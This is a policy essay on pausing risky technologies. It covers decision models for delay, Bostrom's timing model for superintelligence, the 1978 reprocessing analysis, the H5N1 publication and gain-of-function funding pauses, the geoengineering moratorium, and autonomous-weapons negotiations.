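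The participants that matter are those that could release the technology. Adding fifty governments with nothing to sell does not change r, while one capable seller outside the pause can leave every participant worse off than if there had been no pause. The G8 pause on nuclear transfers did well by this measure.

Whether a developer waits also depends on what it expects the other to do. With these same numbers, two developers would both wait if each thought the other's chance of releasing was below a third, and both release if each thought it was higher. Either outcome is possible even if they agree completely about the danger, so ways to check that the other is waiting may be more useful than further argument about the risk.

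The model assumes that the harm is the same whoever releases the technology. That assumption fits a microbe that spreads around the world, but not a product that mainly hurts its users, because a government can still protect its people by keeping the product out.

A leader can also wait for a while without losing much. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical study of pauses in AI development, estimates that a leading developer could pause alone for at most about 12 months before its follower overtakes it. The estimate changes little when the study doubles the assumed length of the final sprint to very advanced AI from 18 months to 36. But this is weak evidence that the estimate is reliable, because the calculation fixes the follower's lag at six months and its catch-up time at 12 in both cases.

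### A calculation for American reprocessing

Heising and Connolly made a real calculation of this type while INFCE was under way. In *Analyzing the Reprocessing Decision* (1978), they asked whether the United States had been right to defer reprocessing. The work was a doctoral project at Stanford University, funded by the Electric Power Research Institute, the American electricity industry's research body.

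The analysts compared three options: permitting reprocessing, with plants running by 1985 at the earliest; delaying the decision; and prohibiting reprocessing by law. They used Bayesian decision analysis, which represents each important uncertain quantity as a range of values with a probability for each. Uranium, for example, might cost anything from $35 to $100 a pound. They based the probabilities on their reading of expert opinion, laid out the possible futures as branches of a tree, and averaged the results for each option. The ranking of the options stayed the same when they changed the assumptions one by one.

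Heising and Connolly measured the benefits from 1975 to 2050 against prohibition and discounted them at 6 per cent a year, which gives later benefits less weight.

| Benefit over prohibition, in billions of 1975 dollars | Permit | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper fuel for ordinary reactors | 11.9 | 3.7 |
| Earlier breeder reactors | 71.9 | 38.6 |
| Total | 83.8 | 42.3 |

Delay therefore cost $41.5 billion, or about $2.5 billion a year. The added risk of theft and sabotage inside the United States came to well under a million dollars in total, so the spread of weapons to other countries was the only serious reason to wait.

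They settled on $12 billion a year, about a tenth of the defence budget, as the amount Americans would pay to avoid one more nuclear-armed state. Deferral would then be justified only if permitting reprocessing raised the yearly chance of a new nuclear-armed state by more than about 20 percentage points ($2.5 billion divided by $12 billion). They thought the real increase was at most 3 points. They based this on a ranking of nine ways for a country to get bomb material by cost, difficulty and availability. Commercial reprocessing received only about 3 per cent of the total, while research reactors with a small, purpose-built plutonium plant came first, at 32 per cent. They concluded that permitting reprocessing was better by a factor of about seven.

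One merit of the calculation is that anyone can examine its parts separately. About 80 per cent of the cost of delay comes from breeder reactors, which utilities never built in the expected numbers. Without them, the cost of delay falls to about $0.5 billion a year and the break-even point to about 4 percentage points, barely above the 3 that Heising and Connolly allowed. Uranium prices later fell below their range, which would have reduced the remaining benefit further. They had tested how their result changed with the quantities they thought uncertain, but the whole nuclear programme turned out smaller than they expected.

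The 3 per cent figure is also doubtful as an upper limit. It describes how attractive commercial reprocessing was to a would-be nuclear state in 1978, given how hard such plants were to build or import. Carter's deferral was meant to keep them hard to get, so a ranking based on that difficulty can't show how far other countries would have gone if the United States had started reprocessing and selling plants itself.

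The final comparison between permitting and delaying also leaves out the value of what people might learn about the spread of weapons in the meantime. In terms of the simple model, Heising and Connolly calculated the cost of delay in great detail and set q at zero. Yet INFCE was then collecting evidence on the two questions that decided their result, the value of recycled plutonium and the prospects for breeders.

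Their estimate also depended on the discount rate. With no discounting, the benefit of permitting reprocessing rose from $83.8 billion to $1,665 billion. An earlier study they cite, by Manne and Richels, put the benefit at $84 billion with a 5 per cent rate and $8 billion with a 10 per cent rate.

### When use teaches more than study

In the simple model, the loss L is permanent, but people can reverse many harms with enough money or effort. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. In practice, L depends on how much damage the technology does before people notice and withdraw it. If they withdrew it after a tenth of the damage, L would fall from 400 to 40, and waiting would lose 2.5 instead of gaining 15.5.

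Real use may also be the only good way to learn about a technology's harms. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, examines proposals to delay AI until its harms are understood. He finds that if regulators learn about those harms from real use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger if adoption is reversible. According to Economic Policy's summary of his work, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, one such harm is the replacement of workers, which is hard to assess before a product reaches the market. If a release is irreversible, regulators may learn about its harms too late to act on them.

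There are intermediate choices between full release and a complete halt. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that raises productivity in many industries but may be open to misuse. Society learns about the danger over time, so it is best to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should be adopted more slowly. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes a similar point about single companies, which can learn from a small pilot while leaving the larger decision open.

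A pilot is useful when harm grows with the amount of use, as with job losses or a drug's side effects. It doesn't help with mirror bacteria, because one escaped culture might be enough to cause the harm. Whether a pilot helps with AI depends on how the model is released, because a developer can withdraw a paid service but can't recall published weights.

Waiting also carries risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an AI laboratory whose existing system poses some risk for as long as the laboratory holds it at the same level. If computing power isn't growing, a pause in which the laboratory learns nothing only prolongs the exposure. If it is growing, the laboratory can move faster afterwards and spend less time at dangerous levels. In the main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to cumulative risk but later avoids 0.201. A pause that begins after about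 month 13 does more harm than good, because the system on hold is more dangerous by then. The benefit of an early pause depends on the assumption that moving twice as fast only doubles the risk per month. If risk rises faster than speed, the rush after a pause could cancel the benefit.

### When delay costs lives

For some technologies, people die waiting for the benefits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this point about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing it to the choice of a heart patient considering dangerous surgery, rather than to Russian roulette, in which a safe person takes a pointless risk. His reason is that about 170,000 people already die every day, and superintelligence might cure disease and ageing.

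His first model compares launching at once with never launching. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching would therefore increase average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent.

Nobody faces exactly that choice, so Bostrom next lets safety improve with time. Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe today and k the rate at which safety work reduces it. People die at a yearly rate m₀ (1 in 40) before the launch and m₁ (1 in 1,400) after a successful one. The best time to launch is

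t* = (1/k) ln[p₀(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately, if the formula gives zero or less. Roughly, people should wait as long as another year of safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than their own chance of dying in that year.

If safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, the best choice under the formula is to launch at once when the initial risk is below about 19 per cent. The best wait is about eight months at 20 per cent and about nine years at 50 per cent. The wait is shorter if progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, or very slow, because waiting achieves little.

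Bostrom's more elaborate models separate the time before advanced AI exists from a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety work to go fastest in the first weeks or months after researchers can examine the real system, and to stay fast for about another year. Many of his scenarios therefore favour pausing for months or a few years once the system exists, and some favour hurrying to reach that point.

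One version of Bostrom's model adds safety tests. The decision makers don't know how dangerous the system is, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe would pass four tests out of five on average, so a single pass is weak evidence that a system is safe. The best plan is to launch after enough good results and wait longer after bad ones, instead of fixing a date in advance. This is close to a conditional exit rule. Bostrom adds that testing is only useful if decision makers let the results change their plans.

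*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* favours an early pause because it counts the danger of having the finished system around, while Bostrom favours a late one because he expects a burst of learning once researchers have that system. A late pause is therefore most attractive if the developer can keep the system secure while researchers study it.

### Replies to Bostrom

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people alive today. Someone who also cares about future generations has much more to lose from extinction and much less reason to hurry, as Bostrom argued in 2003. In the preface to the forum version, he explains that he had planned to analyse that perspective too but left it out for length. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that the narrower view is correct. An analysis that includes future generations may therefore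 support long delays, which are missing from his tables.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, so he disagrees with Bostrom even about what is best for people now alive. That description fits Bostrom's advice to move quickly towards advanced AI better than his advice to slow down before deploying it.

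Attitudes to risk can also reverse the result. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner with realistic risk aversion would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it were almost completely safe. This planner gains less and less from each increase in consumption, so no amount of extra wealth makes up for a substantial chance of losing everything. Bostrom also allows for diminishing returns, but milder ones, using an estimate from research on how patients value extra years of life. That research asked people about ordinary lifespans, so applying the estimate to a choice between 40 years and 1,400 is a large extrapolation.

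His results also depend on how soon doctors could slow ageing without the help of superintelligence. He acknowledges that if they were about to do so, people could reasonably wait decades, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is.

Delay also harms some people more than others. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than the young and comfortable. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. A planner who assumes shared values would therefore underestimate the rival's probability r.

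Bostrom is wary of government-imposed pauses and lists more than a dozen ways they could backfire. For example, developers might move to less careful countries, or unused computing power might accumulate and cause explosive progress once the pause ended. He is more comfortable with a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. If the United States and China were equally advanced, he thinks they might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to check that their biggest computing centres were idle. He worries more about an international body with broad discretion over timing. Its members might reasonably prefer to wait a little longer each time the launch date arrived, and they could postpone the launch indefinitely without ever deciding to forbid it.

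## What the expert study can and cannot settle

Governments ignore many studies, including sound ones. Around 2000, researchers at Harvard University and elsewhere tried to work out why.

### Three tests of an assessment

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, concluded that an assessment needs three qualities. It is credible if its users think it is scientifically sound. It is salient if it bears on a decision they have to make and reaches them in time. It is legitimate if they think the process was fair and took their interests and circumstances into account.

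All three depend on who is judging, so a report that convinces the US Congress may not convince farmers in Zimbabwe. People who can't check the science themselves judge a report by who took part or by whether the organisation has been right before.

An assessment that does well on two of the tests can still fail on the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, which the United Nations Environment Programme presented in 1995, was more than 1,000 pages long and involved over 1,500 scientists (Cash and Clark, *From science to policy*, 2001). It was intended for the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, who later adopted the pause on sterile seeds, but they largely ignored the assessment because the scientists had not asked the questions the members needed to answer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had a different problem in its early years, when participants from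 developing countries complained that too few of their own scientists were involved.

Improving an assessment by one standard can make it worse by another. If officials help choose the questions, the answers are more likely to be useful, but outsiders may suspect political interference. Keeping officials out protects the science but makes it easier for scientists to address the wrong questions. A wider membership is fairer, but it may shift the study towards matters the main decision makers don't care about. INFCE's organisers accepted a trade-off of this kind when they let countries with reprocessing plants lead the work on reprocessing.

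The order of the work can ease these conflicts. In the US National Assessment of climate change, regional groups helped set the agenda before specialists did most of the analysis.

The evidence for the three tests comes from case studies of water management, farm research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. Cash and colleagues first wrote that efforts to link knowledge to action work "only if" they meet all three. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, Cash, Clark and colleagues later claimed only that such efforts are more likely to work if they do. *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)* objects that the tests reflect what scientists value. Drawing on more than seventy interviews with policy-makers in urban water, it proposes applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility instead. Applicability and timing are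 close to salience. Fairness is missing from the new list, perhaps because a city water department must accept its own government's decisions, whereas a country that thinks an international study was unfair can disregard it.

### Two papers on bird flu

In 2011 the journals *Science* and *Nature* each received a paper about H5N1, a bird flu virus that seldom infects people but often kills those it infects. The virus did not spread easily from person to person, but Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin reported that altered forms could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. The NIH, the US medical research agency, had funded both projects.

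The papers gave health officials their first good evidence that H5N1 might be able to cause a human pandemic. They also contained details that someone might use to make a dangerous virus. The US government therefore sent them to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an independent committee that advises it on research that could be misused.

In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details. Its members later explained that they thought the possible harm of full publication exceeded the benefit, and that no one had made such a recommendation in the life sciences before. Their explanation is among the official documents in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and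 bioethics*, the board worried mainly about deliberate misuse and secondarily about accidents in laboratories that repeated the work. Its advice was not binding, but the US government accepted it and began looking for a way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them.

The World Health Organization (WHO) also warned that the H5N1 research must not undermine a framework its members had adopted in May 2011, after years of difficult negotiation. Under that framework, countries share samples of flu viruses and receive part of the resulting benefits. The warning came ten days after the US government announced the board's advice.

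On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on research that made H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and on experiments with the altered viruses. According to Epstein's *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025), they defended the safety and value of their work but acknowledged the "intense public debate" about it. US government agencies that did or funded such research also agreed to observe the pause.

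The WHO brought 22 experts and officials to Geneva on 16 and 17 February. The group wanted the pause to continue until the relevant authorities had settled the safety conditions for further work. It set no date, though the WHO's Keiji Fukuda hoped this would take only months. The group also favoured publishing both papers in full, once officials had explained the research to the public and reviewed its safety. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that two participants did not support full publication: Paul Keim, who chaired the American board, and Anthony Fauci, whose NIH institute had helped pay for the research.

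The board met again at the end of March. It received revised versions of the papers, new unpublished data on the virus in nature, and a classified security briefing. This time it voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further changes. The government agreed on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

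### Why the two groups disagreed

Part of the disagreement came from differences in what each group knew, and the experts narrowed it by looking at better evidence. The researchers presented additional data in Geneva, clarified their results, and then revised their papers. Most of the board concluded that the new versions would not make misuse possible in the near term.

The groups had also been answering different questions. The US government had asked the board to weigh the risks and benefits of publication. The WHO had asked its participants for practical solutions and told them not to debate the wider social concerns. The WHO participants considered how to choose who could see the details, send them the material securely and keep it secret afterwards, and decided that nobody could set up such a system quickly. The board's original advice had assumed that limited sharing was possible.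 In *One Study, Two Paths*, board member Ken Berns says the board reversed its advice partly because no good international mechanism for such sharing existed and no agency was willing to take on the job.

The two groups also had different members. The board had places for specialists in national security, biodefence and law enforcement as well as biology, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*. The Geneva meeting included Fouchier and Kawaoka themselves, editors from both journals, other flu experts, and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP News that the large number of scientists and the WHO's interest in protecting its virus-sharing agreement probably inclined the meeting against restrictions.

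Each group therefore had more legitimacy with some people than with others. People who feared misuse had reason to distrust a meeting where the researchers helped judge their own papers. Health officials in affected countries had as much reason to object if an American committee decided what they could read about a virus on their farms. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that the board's chair said the United States did not mean to dominate a global issue. By March the board was worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful health information.

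These differences still don't explain the final 12–6 vote, since all 18 voting members had the same papers and briefings. The minority thought Fouchier's revised paper could help someone misuse the research soon. They also doubted health officials could benefit quickly, because existing surveillance was too weak to catch a new transmissible strain before it spread. Both are largely questions of fact. Better surveillance data might have settled whether officials could benefit quickly, but nobody could responsibly run an experiment to find out whether the paper would help someone misuse the research.

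Experts disagreed about how deadly H5N1 was. By January 2012 laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, of which 340 were fatal, or 59 per cent. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, the virologist Peter Palese thought this rate too high because the count included only people sick enough to go to hospital. Another group estimated that 1 to 2 per cent of exposed people had caught the virus, which would make it far less deadly. Osterholm and Kelley replied that blood surveys supported a death rate of 30 to 80 per cent. More surveys could narrow that range, but they couldn't determine how much extra pandemic risk a government should accept for a better chance of spotting a pandemic early. Sandman called "How safe is safe enough?" a question of values for society, and thought experts with a stake in the answer should not settle it.

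In *H5N1* (2014), Ehrlich, a retired judge who had sat on the board, compares the dispute to the parable of the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant and then quarrel about what it is. More than two years after the vote, she wrote that there was still no consensus on how to oversee such research.

### How the researchers' pause ended

The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* reports that 40 researchers declared it over on 23 January 2013 because its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". By then the WHO had issued laboratory safety recommendations, and authorities in several countries had reviewed their rules.

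According to WGBH's *Scientists Put an End to Moratorium on Bird Flu Research* (2013), the researchers argued that scientists with official approval had a "public-health responsibility" to resume. Kawaoka said the danger already existed in nature and that stopping research added to it. But the Los Angeles Times' *Controversial bird flu research to resume* noted that the United States, the largest funder of flu research, had not finished its rules. Scientists who depended on American money therefore still couldn't restart.

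The people who had paused their work also decided when conditions were good enough to resume it. They could reasonably say that a full international settlement might take years. But an outsider who distrusted them in January 2012 had little reason to accept their word a year later, and governments determined who went back to work by controlling money and permits.

The US Department of Health and Human Services issued its rules for funding H5N1 research in February 2013. Researchers had to show, among other things, that the virus they proposed to make could also arise naturally, and that they could not answer the same question with a safer method. Officials above the funding agency would then review the proposal.

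### The American funding pause of 2014–2017

In 2014, American government laboratories disclosed that staff had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. These accidents weakened the claim that the best laboratories could be trusted with engineered pandemic viruses, although none of them involved such viruses.

Scientists disagreed publicly. The Cambridge Working Group called for researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until there had been a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that the work was safe and essential, and that the risks and benefits of research are hard to assess accurately because its results are often unexpected.

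On 17 October the White House paused new federal funding for research likely to make influenza viruses or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous or transmissible in mammals. The pause had no set end date and would last until a "robust and broad deliberative process" produced a new policy. Agency heads could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

The process included two public symposia and a study of risks and benefits, which the private contractor Gryphon Scientific delivered in April 2016. Gryphon could estimate how much more harm an altered virus might do than a natural one if it escaped, but it had too little information on laboratory accidents to reliably estimate the absolute chance of an outbreak. It described the benefits of the research mostly in words, so the critics who had asked for a quantitative comparison got numbers only for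 the risks.

Better accident records would have made the risks easier to estimate. The benefits are harder to estimate because no one can forecast what basic research will discover or whether a vaccine maker will use it. Epstein, a policy researcher at RAND, accepts that this uncertainty is normal in science and usually harmless, since only money and effort are at stake. He thinks research that could start a pandemic is different, and that its supporters should have to name specific benefits before the work begins.

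The study took 18 months, and the government then took another 20 to finish the rules. The advisory board made its recommendations in May 2016, and the White House science office published guidance in January 2017. The health department adopted a review procedure in December 2017, which ended the pause for that department. No other department adopted one, so the pause stayed in force for the rest of the government.

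### The review rule and what followed

The new rule covered research likely to produce an enhanced virus that could spread widely among people and make many of them seriously ill. A proposal had to meet eight criteria. Epstein considers the most important to be that the virus must be a credible source of a future human pandemic. Without this requirement, scientists might create a danger that would never have existed outside their laboratory. Another criterion was that the potential risks must be "justified" compared with the potential benefits. The rule didn't define "justified", and Gryphon's study gave no figure that officials could use instead, so they had to judge each case.

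The experts had few cases to judge, because the department had reviewed only four projects by 2024. It approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous parts of the third, and rejected the fourth. But in a survey of American biosafety professionals, 63 out of 361 said that their institutions did research of this kind. Either many of the 63 misunderstood the definition or most of the research was escaping review, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

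Scientists and politicians also argued about what the rules covered. The NIH decided that neither the pause nor the later rule applied to coronavirus research it was funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. After the Covid-19 pandemic began in the same city, Senator Rand Paul accused the NIH of having paid for "gain-of-function" research there, and Fauci denied it. By that term, Paul meant any work that made a virus more dangerous, while Fauci meant work that required the special review. Neither definition could show where the pandemic came from, and Epstein says there is still no definitive evidence of its origin.

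In May 2024 the White House science office issued a broader policy, to take effect a year later. It dropped the requirement that a virus be a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein objects that researchers could now claim that basic knowledge might someday be valuable enough to justify almost any risk.

On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was to take effect, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at least until the science office completed another policy, due within 120 days. He also ordered them to end funding for this research in countries such as China and Iran. The government was again waiting for a definition of the research it wanted to control and a rule for allowing it, more than ten years after the first funding pause.

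Both funding pauses were national, affecting foreign laboratories only if they used American money, and neither covered privately funded research. Under the 2017 guidance, American officials were to encourage similar rules abroad, but it set out no steps for doing so. The researchers' 2012 pause covered several countries without needing any government's agreement, but it applied only to researchers who chose to take part.

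### What returns to governments

Experts settled some questions in these disputes. The researchers' clarifications changed most board members' minds about immediate misuse, and the Geneva meeting established that withholding the details wasn't practical. INFCE's experts had similarly settled some questions about the economics of recycling plutonium. A government that wants to ignore findings like these has to give some other reason for its policy.

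The experts could not settle how much risk was acceptable. A virologist may know better than a minister how a virus spreads, but has no special authority to decide what chance of an outbreak the public should bear. People affected by that choice also disagree because they would gain or lose different things. A laboratory and its funder get much of the credit for a discovery, while an accident could kill people in countries that had no say in the research. Countries that provide virus samples may want a share of the vaccines as well as a safe laboratory. Settling such claims takes bargaining, and the WHO's members bargained for years before reaching their agreement on flu viruses.

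In practice, participants argue about facts and values together. Cash and colleagues point out that opponents of an assessment's conclusions have a reason to stress every uncertainty in it. Experts can also present a preference for caution or speed as a technical judgement, sometimes without noticing.

An assessment body can help officials see where its experts disagree by publishing the reasons on each side. The American board gave the reasons of both the 12 members in the majority and the 6 who dissented, so officials could tell that they differed about how easy misuse would be and how soon the benefits would come. INFCE's reports recorded no dissent, so governments could not tell from them where the experts disagreed.

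### When shared expert belief moves governments

The political scientist Peter Haas argued that experts who belong to an "epistemic community" can do more than narrow disputes: they can change what governments want. He meant a network of recognised professionals who share values, a policy goal, standards for judging evidence and beliefs about what causes a problem. Governments turn to these experts when uncertain, and some of the experts then take posts from which they can shape policy.

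Haas's main evidence came from the Mediterranean. In 1975 the countries around the sea adopted a joint plan against pollution, even though some of them were enemies. A treaty followed in 1976 and a protocol on pollution from land in 1980. Haas found that ecologists and marine scientists, with support from the United Nations Environment Programme, had gained influence inside national administrations. Governments where these scientists had the most influence tended to adopt the strongest measures. Algeria's leaders at first saw pollution control as a threat to economic development but later came to support the plan.

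This is better evidence than a single success, because Haas could compare countries with more and less expert influence. But it doesn't rule out that governments already worried about pollution were more willing to hire ecologists. Many also had tourist beaches to protect, so the experts were asking for something that served those countries' economies.

The experts Haas studied shared values and a policy goal as well as scientific beliefs. The bird flu experts did not, since many virologists thought the greater danger was stopping the research, while many security specialists thought it was publishing it. INFCE's engineers understood one another's calculations well enough, but they worked for governments that wanted different things from plutonium. A joint study can bring experts' views of the evidence closer together in a year or two. It will probably take longer for them to develop a common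 goal and gain enough influence at home to pursue it. In the Mediterranean, this took much of a decade.

The scientists who oppose making mirror bacteria fit Haas's description more closely, because they agree about both the danger and what to do about it. They also have an easier task than the ecologists had in Algeria, since no government yet depends on mirror bacteria.

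## Who takes part and how decisions are made

Before governments can bargain over how much risk to accept, they have to settle who takes part and what counts as an agreement.

In the simple model of waiting with a rival, only the states and companies that could deploy the technology mattered. But a technology can also harm people who will never own it, and they have a claim to be heard even though they have no technology to hold back. Other participants matter mainly because their involvement makes people trust the process more. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, makes no weapons, but governments find it awkward to dismiss its view of what the laws of war require.

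How much say people have over a technology that affects them depends on the technology. A community can refuse a genetic experiment on its own land. Grist, an American environmental news site, reports that Indigenous organisations, including one from the Amazon basin, want rules on free, prior and informed consent before anyone considers such research. No country could refuse reflective particles in the upper atmosphere in the same way, because they would spread around the world and might change rainfall far from where aircraft released them. Nearly everyone would be exposed, but few governments or companies could carry out the technique on a large scale.

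### The 2010 decision on climate geoengineering

Climate geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate on a large scale, by reflecting sunlight or removing carbon dioxide from the air. On 29 October 2010, in Nagoya, Japan, the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted decision X/33. One paragraph of the decision, 8(w), deals with geoengineering.

Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate Change and Biodiversity*, governments are to ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place "until there is an adequate scientific basis on which to justify such activities" and they have properly considered the risks to nature and the social, economic and cultural effects. This applies while there are no global, transparent and effective controls based on science.

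The members were clearer in their 2008 decision on ocean fertilisation (adding nutrients to the sea so that algae grow and absorb carbon dioxide). That decision, quoted in a briefing by ETC Group (2024), required both an adequate scientific basis and a working system of global control before anyone went ahead. In the 2010 text, the controls are only a background condition. A government could argue that the pause ends once the world has proper controls, or once the science is good enough, and its opponents could reply that both are necessary.

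According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, the 2010 decision exempts small research studies if researchers carry them out in a controlled setting, show that they need the data, and respect the Convention's rule against damaging other countries' environments. The 2008 exemption was narrower in that it covered only coastal waters. Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2019), points out that the smallest experiments generally fall outside the 2010 decision anyway, because it covers only activities that may affect biodiversity. A footnote also excludes some forms of carbon capture and storage. Nobody has settled how large an outdoor test has to be before the decision covers it.

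The paragraph is part of the decision's non-binding guidance, even though "ensure" sounds like a command. Much of the money for research on reflecting sunlight comes from the United States, which had no vote in Nagoya because it signed the Convention in 1993 but never ratified it.

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related geoengineering* records that in 2012 the members took note of three later studies, which covered the effects on biodiversity, existing regulation, and the views of Indigenous and local communities. They reaffirmed the paragraph but did not decide whether the studies brought them closer to ending it. As with sterile seeds, they had appointed nobody to judge when the science was adequate. In a later decision, available on the United Nations treaty portal InforMEA, they noted that very few members had reported what they were doing to carry out the paragraph.

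At their 2024 meeting in Cali, Colombia, the Convention's members reaffirmed the pause by consensus and urged governments to implement it. Campaigners at ETC Group (2024) thought this went further than the original decision, and credited Pacific island states, led by Fiji, with setting out the reasons. These states are highly exposed and have almost no means of carrying out geoengineering themselves. Because the decision required consensus, they had as much power over the wording as any large economy.

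In 2016, the same member governments rejected campaigners' call for a moratorium on gene drives, according to Scientific American's *Gene Drive Moratorium Shot Down at UN Meeting*. Gene drives are engineered genes that spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance would allow. Andrea Crisanti, a researcher who hopes to use them against malaria, was relieved because he had feared that a moratorium would make his work harder. The main difference from 2010 was probably that scientists already had a specific and popular use for gene drives in mind.

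### Switzerland's proposals and the companies

The Convention had a pause but no continuing study. Switzerland tried twice to start a study in another forum, the UN Environment Assembly, which includes every UN member. In March 2019 it and about ten other countries asked for an assessment of geoengineering and of how governments might control it. The United States and Saudi Arabia objected, and the sponsors withdrew the proposal.

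Switzerland returned in February 2024 with a plan for an expert group on reflecting sunlight. This time much of the resistance came from African governments, supported by some Latin American and Pacific states, which feared that an official study would make the technique look acceptable. They wanted the Assembly to favour an agreement not to use it. Other governments would not accept that, and Switzerland again withdrew its proposal.

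The two forums had different members, which may help to explain their different results. Governments could agree on a pause in the Convention without the United States, but the United States could help to stop even a study in the Assembly. The 2024 failure also shows that people exposed to a technology may distrust an assessment as much as the technology's developers do, because they may see the choice of question as a concession.

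Companies have begun to sell solar geoengineering. In 2022 Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons over Mexico carrying sulphur dioxide, in amounts far too small to cool anything measurably. It offers "cooling credits" for such releases. In January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would ban these experiments, citing the Convention's moratorium. A non-binding recommendation can therefore still give a government a reason to act at home.

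Stardust, a company with American and Israeli roots, is more ambitious. It announced in October 2025 that it had raised $60 million to develop reflective particles and the equipment to spread them, and it hoped to begin small outdoor tests in 2026. It says it would deploy its technology only for governments. If so, restraint depends mostly on the few governments that might buy it, and the most likely buyer has never joined the Convention.

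### Autonomous weapons and the search for consensus

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention after a person has activated it. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. A remotely controlled drone doesn't count if a person chooses each target.

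In April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, proposed something very close to a pause-and-assess process for lethal autonomous weapons. He asked every state to declare a national moratorium on testing, producing, transferring and using them until governments had agreed on an international framework. He also called for a high-level panel to study the legal and technical questions in the meantime, but no government declared a moratorium.

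Governments began the study but did not adopt the pause. They held it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other things. Experts met informally each year from 2014 to 2016, and a formal group of governmental experts took over in 2017. The treaty has 128 member states, which decide by consensus.

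That rule brought the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons into the talks, and let any of them stop an agreement. The 2021 Review Conference ended without progress after eight years of work, and The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and others had blocked movement towards binding rules. In 2023 the members gave the experts a more modest task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". An "instrument" could be a treaty or a political declaration, so members who disagreed about which to adopt could still work on the same draft.

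According to a UN transcript, the experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, and their chair then presented it to the committee preparing the next Review Conference. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, recorded that by August more than 70 states, including 66 members of the treaty, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft.

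Some members also used procedure to limit discussion. In 2025 the annual meeting of members lasted 31 minutes and skipped its general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. Stop Killer Robots complained that an earlier informal meeting on the draft had excluded observers, including the humanitarian organisations that give the talks much of their public standing. Closed meetings may make it easier for diplomats to compromise, but they also keep outsiders from knowing who refused.

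At the Review Conference of November 2026, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to a Reuters report relayed in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russian objections to the rules of procedure led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). The delegates spent hours on a few words and finished after four in the morning on 21 November.

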